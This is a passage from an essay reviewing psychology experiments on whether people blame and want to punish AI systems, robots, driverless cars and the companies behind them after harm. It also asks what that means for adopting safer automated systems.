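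Opinion polls are unlikely to settle how the public would react. *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) found, in two studies with nationally representative samples, that people support laws based on deterrence in the abstract but reject the results of applying them. Voters might similarly approve of a rule that punishes AI companies only when doing so would make the public safer, then turn against it after the first guilty company goes unpunished.

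### What makes punishment satisfying

Even if people want someone punished after a fatal crash, punishment might not make them happier. In *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (2008), Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert had people play a game for money in which one player urged the others to cooperate and then cheated them. People expected that punishing the cheat would make them feel better, but those who punished him felt worse than those who had no chance to, apparently because they kept thinking about him for longer.

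If the same were true of deaths caused by AI, a prosecution might prolong public anger instead of ending it. But losing a little money in a game is very different from losing a child, and a bereaved parent will not move on just because there is no trial. The researchers also found that people fail to anticipate how different punishing someone feels from watching someone else do it. Most of the public would only watch a company's trial, so they may not feel the unhappiness that people felt after punishing the cheat.

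Punishment sometimes disappoints the people who carry it out. The psychologist Mario Gollwitzer's explanation is that punishment is partly a message, and people who punish want to know that the offender understood it. In his 2011 work with Meder and Schmitt, people who had retaliated against an unfair partner were more satisfied when the partner's reply showed that he understood why.

Aharoni, Simpson and colleagues (2022), in *A Painful Message*, gave 514 American adults summaries of a theft or an aggravated robbery, and varied whether the offender had suffered from his punishment and whether he had come to understand that he had done wrong. Participants were more satisfied with the sentence, and less punitive, if he had either suffered or understood, but doing both satisfied them no more than doing one. The pattern was the same whether they imagined themselves as the victim or as an outsider.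 *What Drives Second- and Third-Party Punishment?* uses the experiment to support the stronger conclusion that people care mainly about making the offender understand and only secondarily about his suffering.

This seems to conflict with the finding that some players punished others in secret, since their targets could not have understood the punishment. But the target's understanding may affect how people feel about a punishment more than whether they impose one. In another study from the same collection, Funk and Mischkowski found that people punished just as much whether or not they would later learn how their punishment had affected the offender.

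A fine on an AI company may therefore be a poor way to satisfy people. *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!* distinguishes three things a punisher might value: the money each side ends up with, the offender's suffering, and the offender's beliefs about why he is suffering. A fine changes the money, but if the company pays it without comment and shareholders barely notice, the public has no sign that the company has suffered or understands why it was punished.

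If an executive hid a fault that later killed people, the public might accept a lighter sentence if she admitted it and showed that she understood what she had done. But people may suspect that a lawyer wrote the admission, and an offender facing prison has a strong reason to pretend. A company that took proper care cannot truthfully confess to wrongdoing. It can acknowledge that its car killed someone and explain how, which might satisfy people who want the death taken seriously but not those who want a confession.

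## Whether punishing a machine satisfies anyone

If fining a company doesn't satisfy the public, and a careful company has no wrongdoing to confess, people could still punish the machine. Suppose the hypothetical city crushed every driverless car that killed somebody, losing $100,000 each time. With 40 deaths a year, this would cost about $4 million annually, or a twentieth of a cent per mile over the 8 billion miles the cars travel. No blameless engineer would go to prison, and the rest of the fleet would go on saving lives. The satisfaction gap would close if people wanted the car punished and felt afterwards that justice had been done.

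Sparrow did not think that destroying a machine would punish it, while Mulligan thought that revenge on a robot could satisfy its victim. Experiments can help show whose view is closer to what the public feels, but they measure different reactions. Someone whose robot lawnmower kills the family cat may blame the mower without wanting it punished, say that it deserves punishment but do nothing, or kick it and feel no better. Researchers have studied all of these reactions, and a result about one often predicts the others poorly.

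### Responsibility for a war crime

Sparrow expected people to "baulk" at holding a machine morally responsible for a death. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany, using his example of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. In their version, a General Smith had sent the aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system that could make its own decisions. All participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how morally responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths.

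People thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but the AI's average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany. In Japan, it was not reliably different from the midpoint.

The table gives the differences between the two versions as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

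| | All three countries | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pilot more responsible than AI pilot | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| General more responsible when the pilot was an AI | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Difference for pilot and general combined (not significant) | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

So people seem to have assigned the general most of the responsibility they did not assign to the machine. Kneer and Christen take this as support for Danaher. If people accepted that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths, they should have rated the AI pilot and its general near the bottom of the scale, but they rated them about as high as two humans.

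But participants in this experiment did not have to say whether anyone should be punished. In a 2023 draft of the paper, Kneer and Christen acknowledge that retributivism is a theory of punishment and may not carry over neatly to blame. They also call the evidence that people are natural retributivists mixed, then set both points aside. The distinction between blame and punishment may matter a good deal. *Hiding Behind Machines*, a study of punishment, reports that after a bad outcome people may be more lenient towards someone who delegated the task to a machine than towards someone who delegated it to a human. The opposite happened to the general. The tasks also differed, so the choice to measure blame or punishment may not fully explain the contrast.

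The example also helps the machine to look guilty, because EMEX2, unlike a car that misjudges a junction, kills on purpose.

### What people say a machine deserves

For *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) recruited 3,315 Americans online and repeated the study with a demographically representative sample of 244. Each participant read about a legal offence in medicine or war committed by an AI program, a robot or a human, acting alone or under human supervision. Participants then rated, on a four-point scale from 0 to 3, how responsible the offender was, how much punishment it deserved and how aware it was of its actions.

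| Average rating | AI program or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People therefore wanted a fair amount of punishment for something they thought was barely aware of its actions. Whether the machine had a body made little difference. People wanted somewhat more punishment for machines and humans acting alone than for supervised ones, but this effect was tiny compared with the difference between machines and humans.

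Participants who read about a machine had already answered general questions about punishing machines, on a scale from −2 to 2. Although they wanted machines punished, on average they doubted that punishment would achieve retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from further offences (−0.75). They did think that machines could learn from their wrongdoing (0.55). They opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96) or have any physical independence (−0.55). Lima and colleagues asked about assets and independence because a machine without money cannot pay damages, and it is hard to imagine a criminal sentence for a machine that has no independence to lose.

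This is probably a contradiction for some people, but the averages also hide a deep disagreement. The punishment ratings for machines had a standard deviation of 1.28, compared with about 1.12 if people had picked among the four options at random. The ratings must therefore have clustered towards the two ends, with many people wanting no punishment for the machine and many others wanting a lot. Lima and colleagues confirm that a significant number wanted none, though they also say that most participants wished to punish the machine despite their doubts.

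People who wanted more punishment also tended to expect it to achieve retribution (a correlation of 0.28) and deterrence (0.34). Wanting punishment was unrelated to believing that the machine could learn (−0.02). Lima and colleagues suggest that reform may nonetheless be the crucial component of the wish to punish machines. Their own figures are evidence against this, because people who wanted punishment for the sake of reform should want more of it the more they think reform will work.

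The procedure may also explain part of the gap between machines and humans. Only the people who read about a machine had just considered whether punishing one makes sense, which could have lowered their ratings.

*People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021) reports a much weaker wish to punish across three studies. Participants met a small humanoid robot, on video in the first two studies and in person in the third. The robot told them that it had been inspecting the railway in a coal mine when it saw a runaway train carrying four miners towards a wall. It could have switched the train onto a side track, killing one other miner, but it did not, and the four died. The robot recounted this flatly to half the participants, while with the others it hung its head, lit its eyes blue and said that it felt guilty and ashamed.

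On a scale from 1 to 7, the 108 Americans in the first study rated the robot's blame for the deaths at 3.13 on average and their wish to punish it at 2.64. The 106 Dutch participants in the second gave averages of 2.59 and 2.18. Both groups blamed the robot slightly more than they wanted to punish it, which seems to conflict with the paper's title. The title is based on a statistical analysis of whether people's beliefs about the robot's ability to think and feel predicted their ratings. In both online studies, these beliefs predicted punishment but not blame, although the blame result for the Americans narrowly missed significance.

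In the third study, with 106 people in a laboratory in Eindhoven, the same beliefs predicted neither. Lee and colleagues conclude that people are readier to punish a robot online than face to face, perhaps because they behave better when experimenters are nearby. This is plausible, since it's easier to be harsh to a video, but the analysis never compared the online and laboratory ratings directly. A relationship that is significant in one study and not in another does not show that people in the second wanted less punishment.

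The groups also differed in what they thought of the robot's decision. Only 35% of the Americans and 25% of the online Dutch participants would have switched the train themselves, compared with 67% of the laboratory participants. Most people online would therefore have done what the robot did, and would have had little reason to want it severely punished. This alone could explain why their ratings were so much lower than those for the offences Lima and colleagues described.

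Lee and colleagues also suggest that people punish a robot because it seems unable to feel. But American participants who thought the robot more capable of feeling punished it more, once the analysis accounted for what they would have done themselves. That would make sense if people think punishment needs a target that can mind it. Among Dutch participants, the effect of perceived feeling depended on how capable of thinking the robot seemed, so neither explanation is safe. Emotion may be a simpler explanation. In the laboratory study, people whose anger and disgust rose after meeting the robot wanted it punished more, and both emotions were more closely related to punishment than to blame.

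### Paying to punish

People can say in a questionnaire that a robot deserves punishment without giving anything up. Ungless and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program gave people an unfairly small share of a sum of money. When participants discovered this, they were willing to give up some of their own reward if the computer also got less, though they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer. Questionnaires may therefore understate the urge to punish machines, because they give people time to realise that it is silly.

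This urge may also depend on how human the machine seems. Yam, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *When your boss is a robot*, found that workers were more spiteful toward robot supervisors that seemed more human. This is consistent with Danaher's doubt that cars and drones look human enough to attract much blame. A chatbot that talks like a colleague may attract far more spite than a car does.

A larger set of experiments suggests that people are less eager to punish after a machine treats them unfairly than after a human does. In *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2025), 2,425 people played two games in a row. In the first, an AI or another human gave a participant an unfairly small share of some money or an unfair allocation of tasks, and the participant could do nothing about it. In the second, the participant could give up some of their own reward to punish a different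 human who had treated someone else unfairly.

| Experiment | Participants | Chose to punish after an unfair AI | Chose to punish after an unfair human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in both games | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| Same, a year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| Same, a year after ChatGPT's release | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| Tasks in the first game, real stakes in the second | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% |

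The rates are much higher in the last three experiments, probably because punishing the unfair player also rewarded a fair one, so some people may have chosen to do it out of kindness. People punished the AI less than the human in every experiment, even after the release of chatbots that most participants would have heard of. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to people blaming the AI less than a human for the same unfairness, which reduced their desire to see injustice punished.

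Nobody in these games could punish the AI, because the wrongdoer in the second game was always a person with no connection to the first game. The experiments therefore do not show that people would pay less to punish an unfair AI than an unfair human. They suggest that being wronged by a machine produces less of the anger that drives punishment in general. Longoni (2025), in *After interacting with AI, our behavior toward people changes*, regards this as a loss, because moral outrage helps people to notice wrongdoing and uphold social norms. It could be good news for the makers of safer AI, because if people have little wish to punish, there is little unmet demand for punishment for the law to satisfy.

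The safety margin model shows how much this could matter. So far it has assumed that an unpunished death carries the same extra weight, r, whether a human or an AI caused it. If an unpunished AI-caused death carries a different extra weight, s, and courts punish nobody for such deaths, the required margin becomes

1 − (1 + r(1 − p)) / (1 + s).

In the ratings that Lima and colleagues collected, the wish to punish a machine was about 59% as strong as the wish to punish a human (1.42 against 2.41). Suppose, for illustration, that s is 59% of r. If r = 1 and courts punish someone for half of human-caused deaths, the required margin falls from 25% to about 6%. If courts punish someone for only a fifth of them, the person would accept AI even if it killed slightly more people than human drivers do.

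A weaker wish to punish the machine may not mean a weaker wish to punish anyone, so the worry about missing culprits may still stand. Participants who assigned less responsibility to EMEX2 assigned more to the general, and those who rated the medical and military offences also wanted punishment for the people and firms around the machine. The allocation games had no general or manufacturer to punish instead. Losing a few dollars to an unfair algorithm is also much milder than losing a relative, so the indifference people showed in the games may not extend to a death.

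### Whether people feel that justice has been done

None of these experiments asked people how they felt after punishing a machine. *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (Eng and Yam, 2026) focuses on this question in a series of studies. In the pilot study, people saw machines as capable of wrongdoing and punished them for it. In Study 1, people who punished a machine felt less strongly that justice had been done than people who punished a human.

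Studies 2 and 3 replicated only some of these findings, so Eng and Yam conclude only that punishing machines "does not consistently restore a sense of justice relative to punishing humans". This only modestly favours Danaher over Mulligan. An effect that appears in only some studies may depend on the kind of machine or harm, and Mulligan never claimed that every victim would be satisfied.

After a fatal crash with no human culprit, a city has to choose between punishing the car, punishing a company and punishing nobody, so it doesn't need to know whether punishing a machine satisfies people as much as punishing a human. Crushing the car could be less satisfying than jailing a guilty driver and still much more satisfying than doing nothing. To find out, researchers would need a group of people who see a machine do harm and then see no punishment. If that group were as satisfied that justice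 had been done as the group that punished the machine, crushing cars would waste money.

People can also feel that justice was done without feeling better. A family might feel that a court had done right by them and still be as miserable as before. In a study that measured only mood, the punishment would look like a failure.

Eng and Yam tested two possible reasons for the lower satisfaction in Study 4: punishment is a way of communicating, and a machine cannot take in the message, or punishment is retribution, and a machine cannot suffer it. If people miss the communication, a machine that convincingly acknowledged what it had done might satisfy them, and engineers can already build machines that produce the words. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot with suitable artificial emotions could reduce people's need to punish. If people miss the retribution, an apology will not help,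 because the machine still does not get what it deserves.

A machine's apology may not satisfy people. They have even more reason to distrust it than an executive's apology, because the company wrote it or trained the machine to produce it. They might see it as another way for the company to avoid apologizing itself.

A supplemental study by Eng and Yam explored whether people left dissatisfied by punishing a machine would turn their aggression on innocent human bystanders. That would be a small-scale version of the scapegoating Danaher fears. It would also contrast with the allocation games, where people treated unfairly by an AI became less inclined to punish another person. Both could be true, because people may not be angered by an unfair algorithm, yet may be left angry if they have already decided that a machine did wrong, tried to punish it and got no satisfaction. In that case, a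 public ceremony of crushing cars might do harm by encouraging people to see the car as a culprit and then disappointing them.

### Deletion, retraining and shutdown

To punish a machine, a court might order a company to delete it, retrain it or take it out of service. Ungless and colleagues describe proposals to treat deletion as the equivalent of the death penalty, and putting an offending AI to work for the public good as the equivalent of community service. They consider it an open question whether the public would see any of this as punishment.

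It is doubtful whether deleting an AI would satisfy people who want it punished. Unlike a person who is put to death, a deleted program may have thousands of other copies still running, and the company probably has a backup. Ungless and colleagues cite research in which people did not see being switched off as harmful in itself. In an experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, participants hesitated to turn off a social robot only when it objected and said that it was afraid of the dark. So people may feel that they are punishing a machine only if somebody has designed it to protest. They may then also feel that they are being cruel, which is a poor basis for public satisfaction. Building machines that really mind punishment, so that the threat of it would deter them, raises the worse problem of creating suffering on purpose.

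Destroying a physical object may be different, as attitudes to dangerous animals suggest. *Judging the Goring Ox* (2014) used animals to study retribution because punishing one cannot deter the others. The greater the loss from an attack, the more strongly people thought the animal deserved to die. They also thought the animal that had attacked deserved to die more than an almost identical animal of the same species did. People might similarly want the particular car that hurt someone to be destroyed.

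Safety may still explain part of that preference. A dog that has killed is more likely to kill than one that hasn't, so people could reasonably choose the guilty dog without wanting retribution. This reason doesn't apply to a driverless car that has hit a pedestrian, because it runs the same software as the rest of its fleet and, unless it has a faulty part, is no more dangerous. Researchers could therefore ask people whether they would rather crush the car involved in a death or an identical one from the same depot. A strong preference for crushing the car involved would be about as clear a sign of a desire for retribution against a machine as an experiment could provide.

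Retraining does the most for safety, and the participants who thought that machines could learn from their wrongdoing would expect it to work, but it is hard to see as a penalty. It imposes no burden on the machine and expresses no condemnation, so it meets neither part of the definition of punishment that philosophers of law use. Lima and colleagues add that reprogramming a machine does not teach anyone else that the act was wrong. The participants who thought machines could learn wanted no more punishment than those who did not, which suggests that many of them regard fixing a machine and punishing it as separate matters.

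Suspending the whole service would probably look most like a real penalty, because the public would see the cars disappear and know that the company was losing money. It is also the only one of these penalties that would kill people, about five for each month of suspension, since driverless cars save 60 lives a year in the hypothetical city. A one-month suspension may be justified if engineers need the time to find a dangerous fault. But if they have already fixed the fault and the city suspends the service only to satisfy the public, five more people die for a punishment that may not leave anyone feeling that justice has been done.

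## Where blame goes when a machine does harm

Before a city suspends a taxi service or crushes a car to satisfy the public, it should find out whether people already blame somebody else. A driverless car has a manufacturer, programmers and an operating company, and many automated cars still have a human behind the wheel. If people readily blame one of these, the public already has a culprit. Most of the experiments measured blame rather than the wish to punish, so they can identify likely targets but can't show that punishing one would satisfy anybody.

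### Whether people judge machines more harshly

Researchers usually test for a double standard by telling two groups the same story, with a human causing the harm in one version and a machine in the other, and their results conflict.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed a machine driver more than a human one for crashes in complex and novel situations. In two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, people read several short stories about a driver whose mistake caused a crash. Both studies included simple and complex situations, and the second added novel ones, such as having to break a traffic rule to pass a stationary vehicle. The machine received more blame in novel situations even though computers cope badly with surprises, which might have led people to blame it less. The second study's result for simple situations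 was inconclusive. The situation affected blame more than the type of driver did. On a 100-point scale, average blame in the second study was about 73 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

These participants thought the machine more likely than the human to make a mistake, which counts against the idea that people blame machines because they expect them to drive better and feel let down when they don't. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard even while doubting that they can meet it. Alternatively, some participants may have blamed the manufacturer but could express this only by blaming the car, because they rated only the driver.

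Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found the reverse for discrimination in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. They told 804 Americans about a technology company that hired almost no women because either a recruitment specialist or a self-learning algorithm had given women low ratings. Outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when the specialist had discriminated and 61 when the algorithm had. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how prejudiced participants thought the specialist or algorithm was. The researchers had recruited more people after the first 240 showed no reliable difference in outrage, which makes a false positive more likely. But five further studies, covering race, age and gender discrimination, found the same pattern.

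A crash and a biased hiring decision suggest different things about motive, which is central to the explanation in *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021). The researchers collected reactions from 5,904 Americans to dozens of scenarios, each with a human and a machine version. Hidalgo describes the resulting statistical model in a Scientific American article, *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*. In this model, how wrong people think a machine's action is depends almost entirely on how much harm they think it did, while their judgment of a human's action depends on the harm multiplied by the intention behind it.

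A version with invented weights shows why the double standard can run in both directions. Let harm, h, go from 0 to 10 and intention, i, from 0 to 1, and suppose people score wrongness as follows:

- for a human, h × i
- for a machine, h / 2

When h = 10, a human driver who kills someone by accident (i = 0.1) scores 1, and one who kills deliberately (i = 1) scores 10. A machine that kills someone scores 5 in both cases. People therefore judge the machine more harshly than the human when i is below one half, and less harshly when it is above.

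Hidalgo and colleagues' driving scenarios resemble the accidental death. In one, a supermarket's vehicle swerves to avoid a falling tree and seriously injures a pedestrian on the pavement. Participants liked the human driver more than the driverless car, thought the human's action more morally right and were more willing to say they would have done the same. In a separate scenario, a tsunami threatens a town of 10,000, and a politician or an algorithm tries to evacuate everybody, with a 50% chance of success. When the attempt failed and many people died, participants rated the politician much more favourably than the algorithm. They rated the two about equally when the choice was instead to save half the town for certain. People seem to have given the politician credit for trying but seen the algorithm as defective for taking the same gamble.

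The part of the explanation about prejudice is less secure. In *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) ran four studies with 1,252 people, who thought sexism motivated an algorithm more than it motivated a human who had discriminated in the same way. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain the disagreement. Whether an algorithm seems prejudiced may depend on details of the story that nobody has yet identified.

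How much people know about a crash also affects how they assign blame. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, asked 2,647 people to act as investigators after a taxi driver or a self-driving car hit another car at a busy junction and injured its driver. The first description was deliberately vague, and people blamed the self-driving car slightly more (64 out of 100, against 60 for the taxi driver). The difference disappeared after they learned whether the driver or car had wanted the crash, had caused it intentionally, could have foreseen it, was good at driving and had tried to prevent it.

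Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, reached a similar result in three studies with 628 people. In their stories, set in driving, medicine and the military, a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to a harm. People blamed whichever had broken a norm, and blamed machines no more than humans for doing so. Together, the two papers suggest that the double standard in crashes comes partly from guesses people make when they don't know what went wrong.

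People can also think that a human should have known better. Stojilović and colleagues describe six accident scenarios that Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues tested in 2021. In five of them, people blamed the automated car more than the human driver. In the sixth, a car passed a stopped bus and hit pedestrians crossing in front of the bus, and people blamed the human driver more. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that only a human could have understood that a stopped bus probably means people are nearby.

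Early news reports of a crash are often as vague as that first description. A company that quickly publishes the details to escape the double standard could attract more blame. In the investigator experiment, average blame for cars and drivers together rose from 62 to 73 as people learned more, although many of the facts were incriminating ones that the researchers had made up.

### When a human shares the controls

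Many cars today have a human who is supposed to monitor the machine, or a machine that monitors the human. Awad and Levine led five studies of these arrangements, published in 2020 as *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. In most of the stories used in the studies, one driver steered and another monitored. Two of the studies also included cars with a single driver, either human or machine. Every story ended with the death of a pedestrian or, in one study, several pedestrians.

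When the first driver made no mistake and the second intervened and caused the death, people blamed the second far more, whether it was a human or a machine. This agrees with Meier and colleagues. But when the first driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, people blamed the human more than the machine, whichever had been steering.

| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human, out of 100 |
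|---|---|---|
| 1: simple crash stories | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2: simple crash stories | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3: choice between killing one person and killing five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4: realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5: newspaper articles, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The first three studies combined blame with ratings of who caused the death, and all five grouped the car with the company that designed it. The machine's score changed most. In the second study, people gave the machine 76 out of 100 when it was the only driver, 60 when a human was monitoring it and 49 when it was monitoring a human. The fully driverless cars in the hypothetical city would therefore not get the lower scores that machines got when a human was also involved.

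Awad and Levine expect the public to react too mildly to crashes in which the human and the machine driving a car both failed. They worry that juries would excuse manufacturers and leave them with too little reason to improve their cars. They compare this with the period before the 1960s, when people blamed crashes on bad driving and manufacturers had little liability for injuries to a car's occupants. Regulators eventually required manufacturers to design cars that protected people in a crash.

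The prediction is almost the opposite of the fear that the public will reject safer machines because nobody is to blame. But it relies on the early studies. In the largest and most representative one, the human got only 2.6 extra points of blame, a difference unlikely to make jurors excuse a manufacturer they would otherwise punish. Franklin and colleagues argue that small differences can still decide whom journalists write about and whom most people in a social network end up blaming. Such differences might affect headlines more than damages, since jurors have to decide how much to award as well as who is at fault.

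### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human near an automated system who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the human absorbs the blame and this protects the technology and its makers.

After the first fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white side of a lorry's trailer against a bright sky. According to Awad and Levine, the press still tended to blame the driver. A rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators later found no evidence for it.

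However, a human who is blamed more than a machine isn't necessarily a moral crumple zone. In Awad and Levine's stories, the human could have saved the pedestrian and didn't, so some of the blame was fair. The experiments most relevant to Elish's idea are those in which the human could intervene only in theory, or did nothing identifiably wrong.

People want a manual mode because they like to keep ultimate control. But Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found, in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, that the mere existence of one led observers to blame the human more when the AI made a mistake. This complicates the idea that a driverless taxi could win over nervous passengers by letting them slow it down or stop it. A stop button would cost the company very little and might well make the ride more comfortable, but it could also give people a reason to blame a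 passenger who was reading when the car hit someone.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a human or an AI teammate. The team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story didn't reveal which member had caused it. Participants held the employee between 7 and 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI. The difference was 11 points even when the mistake was a filing error.

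People also did this to themselves. In the fourth study, those who imagined being the employee rated their own responsibility at 56 when they had worked with an AI and 45 when they had worked with a human. Participants seemed to reason that the AI had less freedom to act, so the human was the one who could have questioned or overruled it. This reasoning is understandable, since an AI can't take its share of the responsibility, but it holds the employee responsible for an error that nothing in the story connects to them.

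Other evidence suggests that working with a machine can reduce the blame a person receives. *Hiding Behind Machines* cites earlier research in which people who monitored an AI received less blame than people who worked alone. This finding doesn't contradict Nyilasy and colleagues, because the comparison is different. A safety driver might get less blame than someone who crashed an ordinary car, but more than if his partner had been human.

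*Hiding Behind Machines* tested whether people can escape punishment by handing a task to an algorithm. At a German university, 149 participants solved visual puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's payment. For one group the delegate was another person, and for the other it was an algorithm that performed as well as the people in the room. Everyone could then raise or cut the payment of the person whose decision affected them, by up to 40 units (4 euros).

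| After a bad outcome | Average reward for relying on own work | Average reward for delegating |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate was a human | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| Delegate was an algorithm | 8.5 | 13.0 |

Only the difference in the second row was statistically significant. The paper concludes that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a human, but that conclusion depends on comparing the rows. Delegating to an algorithm improved the reward by about 3.5 units more than delegating to a human did, and the published figures suggest this gap could easily be chance. The average response was a reward in every case, even after a bad outcome, so the experiment provides little evidence about serious punishment. Participants were also not reliably more likely to delegate to an algorithm (56%) than to a human (46%).

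### How blame reaches companies

A company is a more plausible target for punishment than an algorithm. In the investigator experiment, people also rated how much they blamed others connected to the crash. The scores below are out of 100.

| Who received the blame | After a crash by a self-driving car | After a crash by a taxi driver |
|---|---|---|
| The car or the taxi driver | about 73 | about 73 |
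| The taxi company | 68 | 35 |
| The programmer | 71 | |
| The manufacturer | 66 | |
| The driving instructor | | 21 |
| The injured driver of the other car | 26 | 21 |

Participants blamed the company about twice as much when it had replaced its driver with a machine. They also blamed the injured person slightly more, perhaps because they assumed the self-driving car was unlikely to be at fault. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale, so they could blame the programmer without blaming the car any less. A jury that had to divide fault among the parties might assign less to each. In the third study by Meier and colleagues, more blame for one party did mean less for the other.

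Hidalgo and colleagues found that blame also shifts to the company for much milder offences. In several scenarios, either a marketing employee or an AI system designed an advertisement that caused public outrage, and people put more of the responsibility on the company when the AI had designed it. They point out that managers often delegate work partly to protect themselves, and that an employee can act as a "firewall" between a failure and management. An AI doesn't provide that protection, so cautious managers may prefer not to use one.

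Hospitals may face the same problem. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026) reports that people held a hospital more responsible for a medical error when it involved AI than when it involved only a physician, and said they would be more likely to complain and take legal action. The University of Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, summarising the two studies led by Jungmin Choi and Yeun Joon Kim, reports that these reactions were weaker when physicians actively worked with the AI instead of simply relying on it.

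This could discourage a hospital from adopting a safer system even if patients were happy with it. In the earlier hospital example, an AI system cuts fatal dosing errors from 100 a year to 50. Suppose 10% of families sue after a human error and 25% sue after an error involving the AI. The hospital would then face 10 lawsuits a year without the AI and 12 or 13 with it, even though half as many patients would die from dosing errors. These percentages are invented, but the hospital would face more lawsuits whenever the AI more than doubled a family's chance of suing. Adoption would be delayed by too much blame for the hospital, rather than by the lack of anyone to blame.

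The hospital could protect itself from blame by keeping a physician closely involved. This may also protect patients if the physician really checks the AI's recommendations. But the hospital could get some of the same protection by making a hurried physician approve hundreds of recommendations a day, as long as the arrangement looked like collaboration. If the blame then fell on the physician instead, he or she would be in a moral crumple zone.

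Companies are sometimes blamed less when a machine does the harm. Bigman and colleagues found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by an employee. One possible reason for the contrast with hospitals is that a sexist recruiter makes the whole company look sexist, while a physician's mistake does little to change how people see the hospital. People can also criticise a hospital's own decision to use AI.

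How a company presents its machine may also affect how much blame the company receives. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human* describes an experiment in which researchers sometimes gave an AI a name, age, height and hobby. People who thought the AI had a more humanlike mind tended to blame it more, and to blame the company less when they had to divide the blame. Danaher's worry that manufacturers might design machines to attract blame is therefore realistic, at least for chatbots, though a company would struggle to do the same with a car.

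*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports that when researchers divided an AI system into a language model and a tool that acted on its output, people thought the tool had done more to cause the harm. A firm that sells an AI assistant might therefore attract more blame than the laboratory that trained the model inside it, although the experiment didn't ask about firms. Blame can also spread to competitors. In the second study in *The AI Double Standard* (2024), with 684 participants, one AI's bad behaviour affected what people thought of AIs in general, but one human's did not affect what they thought of humans in general. This may partly explain why people in Arizona attacked Waymo's vans after an Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg.

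### Too many culprits or the wrong ones

People seem to have no trouble finding someone to blame when a fully driverless car crashes, so the claim that no person or firm takes the machine's place as the target of blame looks weak. The same claim about punishment could still be true, because people who spread blame across a company, a manufacturer and a programmer may not want any of them to suffer much. The participants in Lima and colleagues' study did want the people and firms around the machine to be punished, but nobody has shown that a fine on a car company would satisfy them, and the bank fines after 2008 suggest it might not.

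There may also be plenty of people to blame without any of them deserving it. One group in the investigator experiment learned that the self-driving car was a good driver, had neither wanted nor intended the crash, could not have foreseen it and had tried to prevent it. They still gave the car a blame rating of 52 out of 100. Another group gave a taxi driver in the same position 43, but each group had only about 40 people, so the difference could be due to chance. Both ratings are well above zero, which supports Danaher's premise that people look for a culprit whenever an agent causes harm, and counts against the idea that they see a blameless machine's victim like a victim of lightning. But everyone had already rated the car or driver once, when they knew almost nothing, and some may have been reluctant to move far from their first answer.

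Across the whole experiment, people blamed a car or driver less if it had tried to prevent the crash. They might also blame a company less if it had tested its cars thoroughly, but participants were told about the car's conduct, not the company's. Researchers could describe the same crash to several groups, vary how carefully the company had tested the car, and ask how much punishment the company deserved. If people wanted almost no punishment for a careful company, Danaher's gap would be small in practice, because the public would only want to punish firms that had done something wrong. The gap would be real if people wanted to punish a careful company nearly as much as a careless one, and courts would then face pressure to punish a firm that didn't deserve it.

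In cars with a human on board, the more immediate danger is that people blame the wrong party. The studies of manual modes and loan teams suggest that observers assign a human extra responsibility just for being there. A backup driver is also easier to prosecute, because she is one identifiable person with a duty to watch the road, while a design fault may be the work of hundreds of employees, none of whom did anything a prosecutor could call reckless.

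## Whether a missing culprit lowers acceptance

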